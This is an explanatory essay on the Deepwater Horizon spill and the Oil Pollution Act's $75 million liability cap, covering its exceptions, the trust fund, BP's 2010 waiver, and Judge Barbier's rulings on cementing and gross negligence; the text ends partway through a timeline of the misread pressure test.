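# Deepwater Horizon and liability caps for catastrophic harm

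## The 2010 blowout and the idea of a liability cap

The Deepwater Horizon was a drilling rig working for the oil company BP in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010 the well blew out and the rig exploded. Eleven men died, and oil ran into the Gulf for 87 days. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, the US statute on oil spills, in most circumstances capped the damages an offshore well's operator had to pay at $75 million. BP (2016) put its total pre-tax charge for the accident at $61.6 billion.

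The $75 million limit is an example of a liability cap, a legal maximum on what a party must pay for an accident, however much harm it caused. If a statute caps a company's liability at $10 million and the company causes $4 million of harm, it pays the full $4 million. If it causes $50 million of harm, it pays only $10 million, and the victims bear the other $40 million unless a public fund or taxpayers cover it.

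### The accident and the companies involved

The Macondo well lay about 50 miles off Louisiana in some 5,000 feet of water. After a 29-day trial, a federal judge traced its failure in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law, Phase One Trial* (2014). Drillers keep oil and gas out of an unfinished well by filling it with a dense fluid called mud. The mud has to press on the rock harder than the oil and gas inside press back, but if it presses too hard, the rock cracks and the mud drains away. The range of safe pressures at Macondo was narrow, particularly as the well got deeper. By 9 April BP was 54 days behind schedule and about $60 million over budget, and every extra day cost it roughly another $1 million. It drilled a last 100 feet with little or no margin. The judge found that this decision was dangerous and motivated by profit.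 He also treated it as the start of the chain of events that led to the blowout: debris from the weakened hole got into the steel casing that lines the well, the cement meant to seal the bottom went to the wrong place, and oil and gas could enter.

On 20 April the crew was closing the well so that another rig could later bring it into production. The people in charge of a pressure test misread the result, and the crew then replaced the heavy mud with seawater. Oil and gas pushed up the casing. The drill crew, who worked for the rig's owner, Transocean, did not shut the well in time. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed that should have closed by itself, failed because of poor maintenance. The rig burned for a day and a half and sank on the morning of 22 April, breaking the pipe that joined it to the seabed.

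Stopping the flow took until mid-July. According to the timeline in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law, Phase Two Trial* (2015), responders tried a large metal dome over the broken pipe in May, and in the same month pumped drilling fluid and solid plugging material into the blowout preventer. Neither stopped the oil. Engineers finally capped the well on 15 July and sealed it with cement through a relief well in September. The Congressional Research Service's *Liability and Compensation Issues Raised by the 2010 Gulf Oil Spill* (2011), a briefing for members of Congress, puts the volume at more than 200 million gallons, the most that any spill had released in US waters. (It gives the duration as about 84 days, which is what one gets by counting from the sinking.)

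Five companies matter in determining who pays. The judge assigned the fault shares below under general maritime law. The list of responsible parties comes from *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* (2010), a review by GAO, the audit office of Congress.

| Company | Role at the well | Share of fault | On the Coast Guard's 2010 list of responsible parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP | Operator and main leaseholder | 67% | Yes |
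| Transocean | Owner of the rig and employer of its crew | 30% | Yes |
| Halliburton | Supplier of the cement | 3% | No |
| Anadarko | Co-lessee | Not on trial | Yes |
| MOEX | Co-lessee | Not on trial | Yes |

The Oil Pollution Act deliberately makes a "responsible party" liable whether or not it caused the spill. For an offshore well, that means the company that holds the lease or permit. Anadarko and MOEX were on the list because they had leased the block with BP. Halliburton held no lease, so it was not on the list. Transocean was listed, but the judge later ruled that it was not a responsible party for oil that came out of the well below the surface. The Congressional Research Service explains that making a responsible party liable in this way gives victims somebody to claim from before agencies and courts have worked out who caused a spill.

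BP bore more of the cost because it had agreed by contract to cover certain liabilities of Transocean and Halliburton. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana held those agreements enforceable. For example, Transocean, as an operator of the well, owed the federal government removal costs (the cost of containing and cleaning up the oil), but BP ended up with the debt.

### $75 million against $61.6 billion

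BP's charge was about 820 times the cap, but the two figures measure different things, so the ratio doesn't show how far BP exceeded the cap.

The cap applied to "damages" under one statute, roughly the losses of people, businesses and governments other than clean-up costs. The $61.6 billion is an accounting total for everything BP paid or expected to pay because of the accident. It includes clean-up costs, which the Act never capped for offshore wells, as well as settlements with governments and claims by BP's own investors. In June 2016 BP agreed to pay $175 million, more than twice the cap, to people who bought its shares after the explosion. The total is before tax, and the after-tax charge was $44.0 billion.

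A closer comparison uses only early payments to private claimants. By 21 October 2010, six months after the spill began, BP and the trust it had set up for claims had paid individuals and businesses $1.877 billion, according to unaudited figures from BP's website that GAO reproduced. That is about 25 times the cap, excluding fines and clean-up costs. Some of those payments may have been for injuries outside the Act, so even this comparison isn't exact, but it is close enough to show that the gap between BP's payments and the cap isn't only an artifact of accounting.

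If BP had stopped paying at the $75 million cap, claimants would have turned to the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, a federal fund financed mainly by a tax of a few cents on each barrel of oil. The fund could spend at most $1 billion on any one spill, including both the government's response and private claims. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the cap and the fund together might cover ordinary spills but could not cover a catastrophic one. At the time, BP estimated the spill's total cost at about $41 billion.

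### The bargain in the 1990 Act

Limits on what a shipowner must pay are much older than offshore drilling. Faure and Wang (2008), in *Financial caps for oil pollution damage*, describe them as a long tradition in maritime law, though they ask in their subtitle whether the tradition was "a historical mistake". An 1851 American law generally limits a vessel owner's liability to the value of the ship after the accident plus any freight still owed. A wreck is worth very little, so the worse the accident, the lower the limit tends to be. Transocean invoked this law after the Deepwater Horizon sank. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana denied it the limit, because the law protects only an owner who had no part in the fault and no knowledge of it, and Transocean knew, among other things, that its crews lacked training on a key piece of safety equipment. The 1851 limit does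 not apply to oil spill claims under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

Congress argued over a general oil spill law for 14 years before passing one. The grounding of the tanker Exxon Valdez in Alaska in March 1989 ended the argument. Moorman and Stone write in *Introducing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990* that three more offshore spills within 24 hours added to the public alarm. *1990 Oil Spill Bill* (1990), a memo from the week of the final votes, records votes in favor of 99 to 0 in the Senate and 360 to 0 in the House. President George H. W. Bush signed the bill on 18 August 1990.

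The Act imposes strict liability, which is liability for harm without proof of fault. A shrimper who loses a season to an oil spill has to show only that the oil came from the company's well and that it cost him money. Under the ordinary rule of negligence, he would also have to show that the company was careless, which takes engineers, documents and years in court. The company can avoid liability only by proving that the spill was caused solely by an act of God, an act of war or, under strict conditions, an unconnected third party. The Congressional Research Service's *Oil Pollution Act of 1990 (OPA)* (2010) adds that liability is joint and several, so a claimant may pursue any one of several responsible parties for the whole amount, up to any limit that applies to that party.

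In exchange for giving claimants a simpler case against a known defendant, the Act caps the damages that defendant must pay. The Act is structured as a bargain, but that doesn't mean the oil industry did well out of it in 1990. Moorman and Stone wrote that the Act "enormously expanded" the potential liability of those who spill oil. Earlier law had set much lower limits, and under the Clean Water Act only the federal government could recover the cost of removing oil. The new Act let anyone who had helped with an approved clean-up recover those costs, and it made spillers liable for more kinds of losses. Much of the liability it capped was therefore new.

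The level of the cap is harder to defend. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Exxon Valdez spill caused about $1 billion in damage to natural resources, in 1990 dollars, on top of some $2 billion in clean-up costs. That spill led to the Act, yet its damage to natural resources alone was more than 13 times the Act's cap on an offshore operator's liability for all damages. The Act does have separate limits for ships like the Exxon Valdez.

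The usual argument for capping liability is that it keeps a risk insurable, meaning that private insurers will cover it at a price that the companies running the risk will pay. An insurer that knows the most it can lose on a client can set a premium and hold money in reserve for the loss. If the loss has no upper limit, the argument goes, the insurer will charge too much or refuse cover, and then either the industry will shut down or companies will operate uninsured. Because this reasoning isn't specific to oil, it is also applied to other industries that can do more harm than insurers are willing to cover.

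The Act links the cap directly to insurance. A shipowner has to show, through an insurance policy or its own finances, that it can pay the full amount of its capped liability. Offshore operators in federal waters have to show that they can pay between $35 million and $150 million, depending mostly on the size of the worst spill their well could cause. Unlike the shipowner's amount, this one can't be set to match the operator's full liability, because liability for clean-up has no cap.

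### Lifted, waived, bypassed

A liability cap protects a company only if no exception applies, the company invokes the cap, and the claims are of a kind the cap covers. It helps to have a separate term for each way this protection can fail.

A statutory exception can lift a cap. For example, a law might cap a pipeline company's damages at $50 million unless the company broke a safety rule. If a court finds that skipping a required inspection caused a leak, the company owes the full damages. The Oil Pollution Act has several such exceptions. Its cap does not apply if gross negligence (an extreme lack of care) or willful misconduct caused the spill, or if the responsible party or a contractor working for it caused the spill by breaking a federal safety, construction or operating rule. The cap also does not apply if the responsible party fails to report the spill or refuses to cooperate with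 the clean-up.

These exceptions partly restore the need to prove fault, which strict liability had removed. Claimants can recover the first $75 million without proving that anyone did anything wrong. To recover more, they must prove serious fault or a broken rule, unless the company has failed to report or cooperate, and that proof takes time. The Coast Guard office that runs the trust fund, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, has observed that liability limits are "not usually well defined until long after response". At Macondo, the judge's findings on fault came more than four years after the explosion, which is too long for a fishing business with no income to wait.

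A company can also voluntarily give up, or *waive*, its cap. For example, a refinery with a $20 million limit might promise to pay every valid claim because it needs the goodwill of the surrounding town. Claimants then get their money without a fight over fault, but only if the company stays willing and solvent. BP had promised, in public and in court filings, to pay above its statutory limit, but GAO warned in November 2010 that the government's exposure still depended on BP's financial condition and its "continuing resolve" to keep its word.

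Finally, claims can *bypass* a cap because they fall outside its scope. Suppose a law caps what a chemical company owes its neighbors for lost earnings. After an explosion, the company pays the neighbors the capped sum, but it also pays a large fine to the regulator and a settlement to its shareholders, which the cap doesn't cover. The cap is still in force and the company has given nothing up. Bypassing matters more when many other laws apply to the same accident, as they do to an oil spill. GAO listed federal statutes, common law, securities law and state law, while the $75 million limit applied to damages under one federal statute.

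## What the Oil Pollution Act's $75 million cap covered

Section 2704 of the U.S. Code's *Navigation and Navigable Waters* title sets the cap. For each incident, a responsible party for an offshore facility, such as a well or a platform, owes at most "the total of all removal costs plus $75,000,000". If a spill costs $300 million to clean up and does $200 million of other harm, the responsible party owes the full $300 million for the clean-up but only $75 million for the other harm.

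The *Oil Pollution Act of 1990* defines an "incident" to include a "series of occurrences having the same origin", so 87 days of oil from one well count as one incident with one cap. The Congressional Research Service reads the limit as applying to each responsible party separately, which matters when several companies share a lease.

### Removal costs and damages

Removal costs include the cost of containing and cleaning up oil, and of preventing pollution when a spill threatens. Governments and tribes can recover these costs from the operator. Private parties can too, if their work was consistent with the National Contingency Plan, the federal plan for responding to spills. For example, a marina owner who lays floating barriers in line with the plan can recover their full cost from the operator, regardless of the cap.

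The $75 million applies to everything else the Act makes a responsible party pay for. The U.S. Code lists six kinds of damages:

| Loss | Who may claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to natural resources, including the cost of assessing it | Federal, state, tribal and foreign trustees | Restoring an oiled marsh |
| Damage to property | Its owner or tenant | A ruined dock |
| Lost subsistence use of natural resources | Anyone who uses them that way | A family that eats the fish it catches |
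| Lost taxes, royalties, rents and fees | Federal, state and local governments | Rent from a closed public marina |
| Lost profits and earnings | Any claimant | A shrimper's lost season |
| Extra public services | State and local governments | Overtime for firefighters |

A very large number of people can claim lost earnings because, as GAO points out, claimants don't have to own the damaged property or resource. A hotel can claim for canceled bookings even if the county owns the oiled beach. But all six kinds of damages share one $75 million limit. Suppose a spill costs 5,000 businesses $60,000 each, or $300 million in total. Even if no government claimed anything, $75 million would cover only a quarter of their losses.

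### Limits for ships, onshore facilities and drilling rigs

Other sources of oil have different limits. The table lists the original figures, taken from section 2704 as amended in 2006, and the figures in force in 2010, from GAO and the Environmental Law Institute's *Liability Limits Under OPA*.

| Source of the oil | Limit in the statute | Limit in 2010 | Does clean-up count toward the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
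| Offshore facility | All removal costs plus $75 million | Unchanged | No |
| Onshore facility | $350 million | Unchanged | Yes |
| Deepwater port | $350 million | $373.8 million, with a lower limit for one port in Louisiana | Yes |
| Single-hull tanker over 3,000 gross tons | $3,000 per ton or $22 million, whichever is greater | $3,200 per ton or about $23.5 million | Yes |
| Other tanker over 3,000 gross tons | $1,900 per ton or $16 million, whichever is greater | $2,000 per ton or about $17.1 million | Yes |
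| Ship that is not a tanker | $950 per ton or $800,000, whichever is greater | $1,000 per ton or $854,400 | Yes |

The limits differ in what they cover, shown in the last column, as well as in their dollar amounts. For a ship or an onshore facility, the limit covers clean-up and damages together, including what the company spends on its own clean-up. If the owner of an onshore storage tank spends $350 million on removing oil, it has reached its limit and owes no damages under the Act to the businesses it harmed. An offshore operator that spends the same amount still owes up to $75 million in damages.

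One possible reason for the difference is that a ship can't spill more oil than it carries, while a well can keep flowing until someone stops it. Leaving clean-up costs uncapped makes the operator pay for a long response. But the damages limit doesn't account for how much a well could spill. A tanker's limit rises with its size, whereas the $75 million limit is the same for a small well in shallow water as for a high-pressure well under 5,000 feet of water.

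Inflation also reduced the real value of the offshore limit. Section 2704 requires the President to adjust the limits at least every three years for significant increases in consumer prices. Congress raised the tanker limits in 2006, from $1,200 per gross ton to $3,000 for single-hull ships and $1,900 for others, and a later adjustment raised them again. The offshore limit was still $75 million in April 2010, and regulators raised it only after the spill.

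The Deepwater Horizon was both a vessel and a piece of drilling equipment, and the Act has a special rule for such rigs, which it calls mobile offshore drilling units. When one discharges oil on or above the water's surface, the Act first treats it as a tanker. If the costs exceed the tanker limit, the Act then treats the rig as an offshore facility, but reduces the facility limit by the amount already owed under the tanker limit.

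Suppose a rig of 30,000 gross tons spills fuel from its deck, causing $200 million in damages and no clean-up costs. At the 2010 rate of $2,000 per ton, its liability limit as a tanker is $60 million. Its $75 million limit as an offshore facility is reduced by that $60 million, leaving $15 million. The total is $75 million, so the special rule changes who pays first but doesn't give claimants a second full cap to collect from.

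The rule covers only oil discharged on or above the water's surface, so it didn't make Transocean a responsible party for the oil from the well, which was nearly all the oil spilled at Macondo.

### What lifts the cap

Under section 2704, gross negligence, willful misconduct or a breach of a federal safety, construction or operating rule lifts the cap only if it "proximately caused" the incident. The exception for broken rules is the broadest because it covers ordinary mistakes as well as serious or deliberate violations. Detailed federal rules govern offshore drilling, so investigators of a blowout are more likely to find a violation.

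The exceptions also cover fault by the operator's employees, its agents, and anyone "acting pursuant to a contractual relationship" with it, apart from railroads that merely carry its goods. This matters offshore, where an operator may hire one company to drill and another to supply the cement. If the cement company breaks a federal testing rule and the well blows out as a result, the operator can lose its cap even if it didn't know about the violation.

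The Act doesn't define "proximately caused". In ordinary legal usage, a proximate cause is one connected closely enough to the harm for the law to hold someone responsible. Courts often ask whether the harm was a foreseeable result of the conduct. If a platform has too few fire extinguishers, in breach of a federal rule, and its well blows out because of bad cement, the breach didn't cause the spill, so it doesn't lift the cap. The connection is much closer if the company skipped a required test of the blowout preventer and the preventer failed because of a fault the test would have found.

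Many cases will be harder than these. Suppose a company failed to keep required maintenance records, and a manager who had seen complete records might have ordered a repair. Whether the missing records proximately caused the spill depends on what the manager would have done, which lawyers could dispute at length.

An accident can have more than one proximate cause, so a violation can lift the cap even if other companies' mistakes also contributed to the spill. By contrast, a complete defense, such as an act of war, frees the company from liability only if the outside event was the sole cause of the spill.

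After the accident, a company can lose the cap if it fails to report the spill, fails to cooperate, or disobeys certain federal orders about the spill without sufficient cause. These failures also remove the complete defenses, so an owner who conceals a leak from a platform destroyed by an act of war has neither a defense nor a cap. The rules give a company a strong reason to cooperate in the first days, when nobody knows whether its conduct before the accident will lift the cap anyway.

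A separate provision covers facilities on the outer continental shelf, the federally controlled seabed beyond state waters. Their owner or operator must pay all federal, state and local government removal costs, whatever the limits and defenses elsewhere in the Act. So if a hurricane alone wrecks a platform there, the company may have a complete defense against a fisherman's claim for lost earnings, but it must still repay the Coast Guard for removing the oil. Because this duty falls on the "owner or operator", a different category from the responsible party, Transocean could owe removal costs for oil from a well it didn't lease.

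Even when an exception lifts the cap, the Act still provides only for removal costs and the six kinds of damages. The Congressional Research Service found that courts had refused to award punitive damages under it. (Punitive damages are sums meant to punish a defendant on top of compensating the victim.)

### Penalties and claims outside the cap

The cap does not apply to several kinds of claims because they arise under other laws. Section 2718 of the U.S. Code preserves the power of the federal government and the states to impose "any fine or penalty (whether criminal or civil in nature)" for a spill.

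The most important civil penalty is in the Clean Water Act. In 2010 its maximum was $1,100 per barrel spilled, or $4,300 if gross negligence or willful misconduct caused the spill. Unlike the capped damages, this penalty grows with the size of the spill. The maximum penalty reaches $75 million, the same as the damages cap, at about 68,000 barrels under the lower rate and about 17,400 under the higher one. But penalties don't compensate victims directly. GAO listed them among the revenues of the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund.

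Gross negligence therefore both lifts the cap on damages and raises the maximum penalty. Violating a federal safety rule also lifts the cap, but the penalty stays at the lower rate unless there was gross negligence or willful misconduct.

Criminal fines are also outside the cap. GAO lists the Clean Water Act, the Endangered Species Act and the Migratory Bird Treaty Act among the laws that can lead to criminal charges after a spill. A single spill can violate several of these laws.

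The Act's six kinds of damages don't include deaths or injuries either. Families of workers killed offshore have to rely on other laws, such as the Jones Act, which covers seamen, or the Death on the High Seas Act. Injured members of the public can sue under maritime or state law, and shareholders misled about a company's oil business can sue under securities law.

State law could in principle matter more than any of these, because it can cover the same losses as the Act. Section 2718 preserves each state's authority to impose additional liability for oil pollution "within such State" and leaves obligations under state common law untouched. The Environmental Law Institute concludes that the federal limits do not apply to state-law claims. A fishing business that has recovered all it can under the Act might therefore sue for the rest of its losses in state court.

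One difficulty with that route is that the phrase "within such State" is easy to apply to a leaking tank in Louisiana but harder to apply to a well 50 miles offshore whose oil drifts into Louisiana's marshes. The pollution ends up in the state, but the discharge and the decisions that led to it happened elsewhere, so parties could dispute whether state law applies at all.

The other difficulty is that a state can have its own cap. The Louisiana Legislature's 1991 statute, *Limitation of liability*, sets the same limit for offshore facilities as the federal Act, which is all removal costs plus $75 million. Its exceptions are similar, but violations of state and local safety rules can lift the cap, as well as violations of federal ones. The violation or misconduct must also have "primarily" caused the incident, which suggests that a minor contributing cause would not be enough.

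The Louisiana limit refers to "all damages and removal costs" without naming a particular kind of lawsuit, and its text alone doesn't settle whether it would also limit an ordinary negligence claim. The federal Act preserves state claims but doesn't guarantee that they are unlimited.

### The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund

A claimant usually has to ask the responsible party to pay before applying to the trust fund. If the company denies the claim or hasn't settled it within 90 days, the claimant can sue or apply to the fund. The fund also pays when nobody can identify the source of the oil. It doesn't pay for personal injuries or investors' losses, because the Oil Pollution Act doesn't cover them.

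After the government pays a claim, it takes over the claimant's right to recover the money from the responsible party. According to the Congressional Research Service, it can recover under the Act only up to that party's liability limit. Any payment above the limit therefore comes mostly from the tax on oil, which was 8 cents a barrel in 2010. The government may still be able to recover that money under other laws, because section 2715 of the U.S. Code also gives the fund any rights the claimant had under them.

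In 2010, the fund could spend up to $1 billion on one incident, including no more than $500 million to assess and pay for harm to natural resources. It held $1.69 billion at the end of September 2010, enough to reach the $1 billion ceiling. The oil tax had expired at the end of 1994, and the government did not collect it for most of the period until 2006, when the fund's balance fell to $604 million.

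The ceiling applied to everything the fund spent, including money the responsible party later repaid. For example, if the fund spent $600 million on a government clean-up and the operator repaid all of it, the fund could still spend only another $400 million on that spill. BP had reimbursed the government $518.4 million by mid-October 2010, but officials expected the fund to reach its ceiling anyway. Once it did, it could pay no more claims from businesses or states, and federal agencies might have to cover their remaining costs from their own budgets.

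GAO suggested that Congress count only the money that responsible parties hadn't repaid. The administration had already asked for higher ceilings of $1.5 billion and $750 million. Congress adopted those figures in 2022, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Establishment of Trust Funds*.

### How the rules work together in an invented spill

Suppose an offshore well spills 50,000 barrels of oil under the rules in force in 2010. The clean-up costs $400 million, and the spill causes $1,100 million in damages of the kinds listed in the Act. The table uses the maximum Clean Water Act penalty and leaves out criminal fines and claims under other laws.

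| Amounts in $ millions | Cap holds | A safety violation lifts the cap | Gross negligence lifts the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-up | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Damages the operator pays | 75 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Maximum civil penalty | 55 | 55 | 215 |
| **Operator's total** | **530** | **1,555** | **1,715** |
| Damages the operator does not pay | 1,025 | 0 | 0 |

The cap saves the operator $1,025 million. A finding of gross negligence costs it that amount plus $160 million in penalties. Most of the financial risk in a dispute about fault therefore comes from losing the cap, and a safety violation is enough to remove it.

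The operator of an onshore facility with the same costs would pay less, even though its limit is higher. The $350 million limit covers clean-up and damages together, so the $400 million clean-up alone would exceed it. With the lower penalty, the onshore operator would owe $405 million, compared with $530 million for the offshore operator, and would pay claimants no damages.

If the offshore operator's cap holds, claimants must seek the remaining $1,025 million from the trust fund. At best, the operator pays for the whole clean-up directly and the fund has its full $1 billion available for damages, which leaves claimants $25 million short, or more if claims for harm to natural resources reach their separate $500 million limit. If the fund has already spent $300 million on the government's part of the clean-up, it has only $700 million left for claims, even after the operator repays it, and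 claimants are $325 million short. They bear any shortfall themselves unless they can recover it under another law or a government helps them.

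## How the cap ceased to protect BP

BP waived its $75 million liability cap in October 2010, six months after the blowout. A common account is that BP lost the cap when a judge found it grossly negligent, but that finding came in September 2014, in a case about Clean Water Act penalties.

### From a promise to a waiver

On 5 May 2010, while oil was still flowing, BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, told a press conference that the company would not hide behind the cap and would honor all legitimate claims, according to Courthouse News. BP had promised to pay but had not yet waived the cap. Malinowski (2010) reported in *BP May Evade Higher Oil Spill Liability Under OPA* that a senior Justice Department official told senators on 25 May that the Obama administration did not want to lift the cap retroactively. Unless someone proved that one of the Act's exceptions applied, payment above $75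 million depended on BP keeping its promise.

In June BP agreed with the White House to set up a $20 billion fund for claims, more than 260 times the cap. Hals reported for Reuters that the administration had pressured BP to do so. Kenneth Feinberg, who had played a similar role after the September 11 attacks, ran the claims process. *Gross Negligence under the US Clean Water Act and General Maritime Law* (Van Hende and Wawryk, 2014) dates BP's waiver of the cap to that month, but four months later BP's lawyer would not confirm in court that the company had waived it.

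The cap came up on 15 October at a hearing before Judge Carl Barbier, who was in charge of more than 300 consolidated lawsuits over the spill. It is unclear from press reports who mentioned it first. Steve Herman, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, said he was shocked that the defendants were bringing it up, because his side thought BP had already waived it. BP's lawyer, Don Haycraft, repeated that BP would pay all legitimate claims. Herman asked whether that meant all legitimate claims up to $75 million, and Haycraft said he was "not prepared to answer that question in this context". He said he hadn't discussed it with BP and that liability was a matter before Congress. BP said in a statement the same day that the cap "is not relevant". Barbier gave the company a week to state its position in writing.

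BP answered on the following Monday, 18 October, according to the court's stamp, although BP's lawyers dated the filing the 19th. BP (2010) wrote that it "has chosen to waive the statutory limitation on liability" under the Oil Pollution Act. It denied gross negligence and urged Transocean, Anadarko and MOEX to give up their limits too. It also kept its right to seek reimbursement from them and others.

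The waiver removed the cap on BP's total damages, but BP could still dispute individual claims. Suppose a restaurant 100 miles inland claimed $200,000 in lost earnings. BP could no longer reply that it had already paid its $75 million, but it could still argue that the oil hadn't caused the restaurant's losses.

The plaintiffs' lawyers wanted something firmer than BP's statement, so on 1 November they asked for a ruling that the cap should not apply to "any BP Defendant", according to the Southeast Texas Record's *Barbier hears motions in BP MDL status conference*. They may have asked partly because the waiver came from a single subsidiary, BP Exploration & Production, which held the lease.

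### Why BP gave up the cap

BP said it waived the cap because it had promised to pay and had already paid claims totaling many times the limit. The plaintiffs' lawyers attributed the decision to outside pressure. Herman said that the waiver brought BP no legal benefit but that equivocating would have been "a public relations disaster and a political disaster", Fox News reported.

BP might also have expected to lose the cap, since breaking one federal safety rule was enough to lift it and investigators had many rules to check. But poor odds alone don't explain a waiver. Suppose a company faces $10 billion in claims and has only a 5% chance of keeping a $75 million cap. On average, the cap still saves it almost $500 million, so a company that cared only about its legal position would fight to keep it. A waiver makes sense only if fighting would hurt the company in other ways.

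Relying on the cap would have exposed BP to a fight about fault. To lift the cap, claimants would have had to show that BP or its contractors had broken rules or been grossly negligent, and the same evidence could support higher penalties and punitive damages. Ervin Gonzalez, another of the plaintiffs' lawyers, read BP's denial of gross negligence as an attempt to avoid punitive damages. BP's later conduct fits this reading. Even after waiving the cap, it opposed a government motion to lift it, saying it wanted to avoid being "unfairly tainted with regulatory violations" before the trial.

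I find no public document in which BP weighed these motives against each other.

The order of events points most clearly to political pressure. BP made its promise while the oil was flowing, set up the fund under pressure from the White House, and put the waiver in writing only when a judge demanded an answer.

### The cementing rule and Anadarko's cap

The cap still mattered for Anadarko, which held 25% of the lease and had not waived its limit. Before any trial, the federal government asked Barbier to rule that both BP and Anadarko were liable without limit.

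Liability under the Act is joint and several, as Barbier confirmed in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Order and Reasons* (2012). Without a cap, Anadarko could therefore owe all the damages from the spill, although Barbier had already ruled that it could not be held negligent over the drilling. Anadarko could lose its cap even if it had done nothing wrong, because the exceptions cover violations by anyone in a contractual relationship with the responsible party, and BP was its partner in a joint venture.

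The government alleged many violations but relied on two rules that it thought a judge could apply without a trial. One required a well's cementing program to "prevent the direct or indirect release of fluids" from the rock through the well into the sea. The other prohibited companies from creating conditions that posed an unreasonable risk to life, property or the environment.

In February 2012 Barbier refused to lift the cap under either rule. He reasoned that the cementing rule was close to a general ban on oil spills. If breaking it were enough, almost any blowout would lift the cap, and the Act's requirement that the violation "proximately caused" the spill would mean nothing. He thought lifting the cap would be appropriate if, for example, a rule required a particular type of cement, a company used a different type, and the well leaked as a result. As for the rule on unreasonable risk,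 he could not tell whether conditions on the rig had been unreasonable until a trial established what caused the blowout, so the question of Anadarko's cap remained open.

In September 2014, after the trial, Judge Barbier reversed himself on the cementing rule. He wrote that the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana now had "a far better understanding of the importance of cementing in offshore wells". He found that the cementing program's failure to keep oil and gas in the rock was a proximate cause of the spill, but acknowledged that the point was "perhaps moot" for BP. He reversed himself only on cementing, although Van Hende and Wawryk describe the reversal as also covering the rule on unreasonable risk. He did find that BP had broken that rule and two others in its handling of a pressure test, but he didn't rely on those violations to lift the cap.

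The exception for broken rules is much easier to prove than gross negligence, which requires a claimant to show how far a company's conduct fell below the proper standard and, on some definitions, what its staff were thinking. Under the exception, the claimant needs to show only a violation and its causal link to the spill. Even the violation is easy to show under the cementing rule, which requires the cementing program to prevent the release of oil from the well. If oil escapes through the well, the program has not met that requirement.

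The failed cement job at Macondo was enough for BP to lose the cap because the rule required the cementing program to keep the oil in. If the rule had instead required a stability test, BP would have broken it without losing the cap. Barbier found that BP had pumped an unstable cement mixture without a successful stability test, but that the instability didn't cause the blowout, because the cement had gone to the wrong place and would have failed however good it was.

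Under Barbier's 2014 reading, the cap gives an offshore operator little protection in a blowout, which is when the operator is most likely to need it. His 2012 objection still seems sound, and his only explanation for abandoning it was that he now knew more about cementing. Another district judge could prefer his earlier view.

The reversal also came too late to have much effect on private claims against Anadarko. Van Hende and Wawryk report that in October 2011 the company agreed to pay BP $4 billion, more than 50 times its cap, to resolve its share of liability for private lawsuits. MOEX's parent company, Mitsui, agreed to pay nearly $1.1 billion. The companies negotiated these sums with BP, so a court might have ordered different amounts. In the government's case, the *Final Judgment as to Anadarko Entities* from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana rests partly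 on findings about Clean Water Act penalties, which the cap never covered.

### Two definitions of gross negligence

In the same 2014 ruling, Barbier found BP grossly negligent, but the main effect of that finding was to nearly quadruple the maximum Clean Water Act penalty per barrel of oil. The Act doesn't define gross negligence, so BP and the government argued over its meaning.

The government defined gross negligence as an extreme departure from the care that the circumstances require, or a failure to take even slight care. Under this definition, a court looks only at what people did. BP wanted the court to look at their state of mind as well, and to require that they knew about the risk and went ahead with conscious indifference to other people's safety. Suppose a ferry captain sails into a hurricane because he never checked the forecast. He could be grossly negligent under the government's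 definition but not under BP's, because he didn't know about the hurricane.

Barbier adopted the government's definition. He relied partly on the phrase "gross negligence or willful misconduct", which appears in both the Clean Water Act and the Oil Pollution Act. The Oil Pollution Act gives a company's financial guarantor a defense if the company committed willful misconduct, but not if it was only grossly negligent, so Congress must have regarded willful misconduct as something worse. Both sides agreed that willful misconduct included recklessness, so Barbier concluded that gross negligence must mean something less than recklessness.

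He also looked at the law before 1990, when the higher penalty required "willful negligence", which an appeals court had interpreted as reckless disregard of the consequences. Congress replaced that phrase with "gross negligence" in a statute meant to deter spills more strongly, which suggests it wanted a lower standard. BP cited a congressman who had described both kinds of fault as intentional or reckless, but Barbier pointed out that BP had cut a sentence from the middle of the quotation. In that sentence, the congressman said courts consider gross negligence "an extreme departure from reasonable conduct".

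The 1990 change in wording is better evidence than the "or" in the phrase. Legislators often join words with overlapping meanings, so the "or" doesn't prove that recklessness can belong to only one of the two terms.

Barbier added that the care a company must take rises with the danger. He cited an example from an 1822 case, in which leaving a bag of apples unguarded in the street for a short time is ordinary neglect, but leaving a bag of gold there is gross negligence. Macondo called for more care than most of BP's deepwater wells. BP was drilling about 20 of them worldwide and classed Macondo among the five or fewer that carried a higher risk.

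A 2013 decision by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind Barbier, had left unclear which definition was correct. Barbier therefore also applied the stricter standard of recklessness and found that BP's conduct met it too. Both findings rested mainly on a single test.

### The misread pressure test

Before replacing the heavy mud in the well with seawater, the crew needed to know whether the casing and cement could hold back the oil and gas without the mud's weight. Crews check this with a negative pressure test. They replace some of the mud with a lighter fluid, so that the inward pressure from the rock exceeds the outward pressure of the fluid, and then release any pressure in the well. If the pressure stays at zero, or nothing flows out, the well is sealed. Any other result, including an unclear one, is a failure. Federal rules at the time did not explicitly require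 the test, but nobody at the trial disputed that it was critical to safety.

The crew could take readings from the drill pipe or from the kill line, a separate pipe from the rig to the blowout preventer. The table follows Barbier's account of the evening of 20 April. Don Vidrine was one of BP's two well site leaders, its senior representatives on the rig, and Mark Hafle was a senior BP engineer in Houston.

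| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4:55 | Transocean's crew starts the test on the drill pipe, its usual method |
| About 5:30 | After abnormal readings, BP's well site leaders decide to use the kill line instead of declaring a failure |
| 6:00 to 6:35 | Pressure on the drill pipe climbs to 1,400 pounds per square inch and stays there |
| About 7:07 | The crew opens the kill line and sees no flow for 30 minutes |
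| 7:55 | The well site leaders declare the test a success, and the crew agrees |
| About 8:00 | The crew starts replacing the remaining mud in the upper part of the well with seawater |
| 8:52 | Oil and gas start to enter the well; Vidrine and Hafle begin a phone call |
| 9:02 | The call ends |
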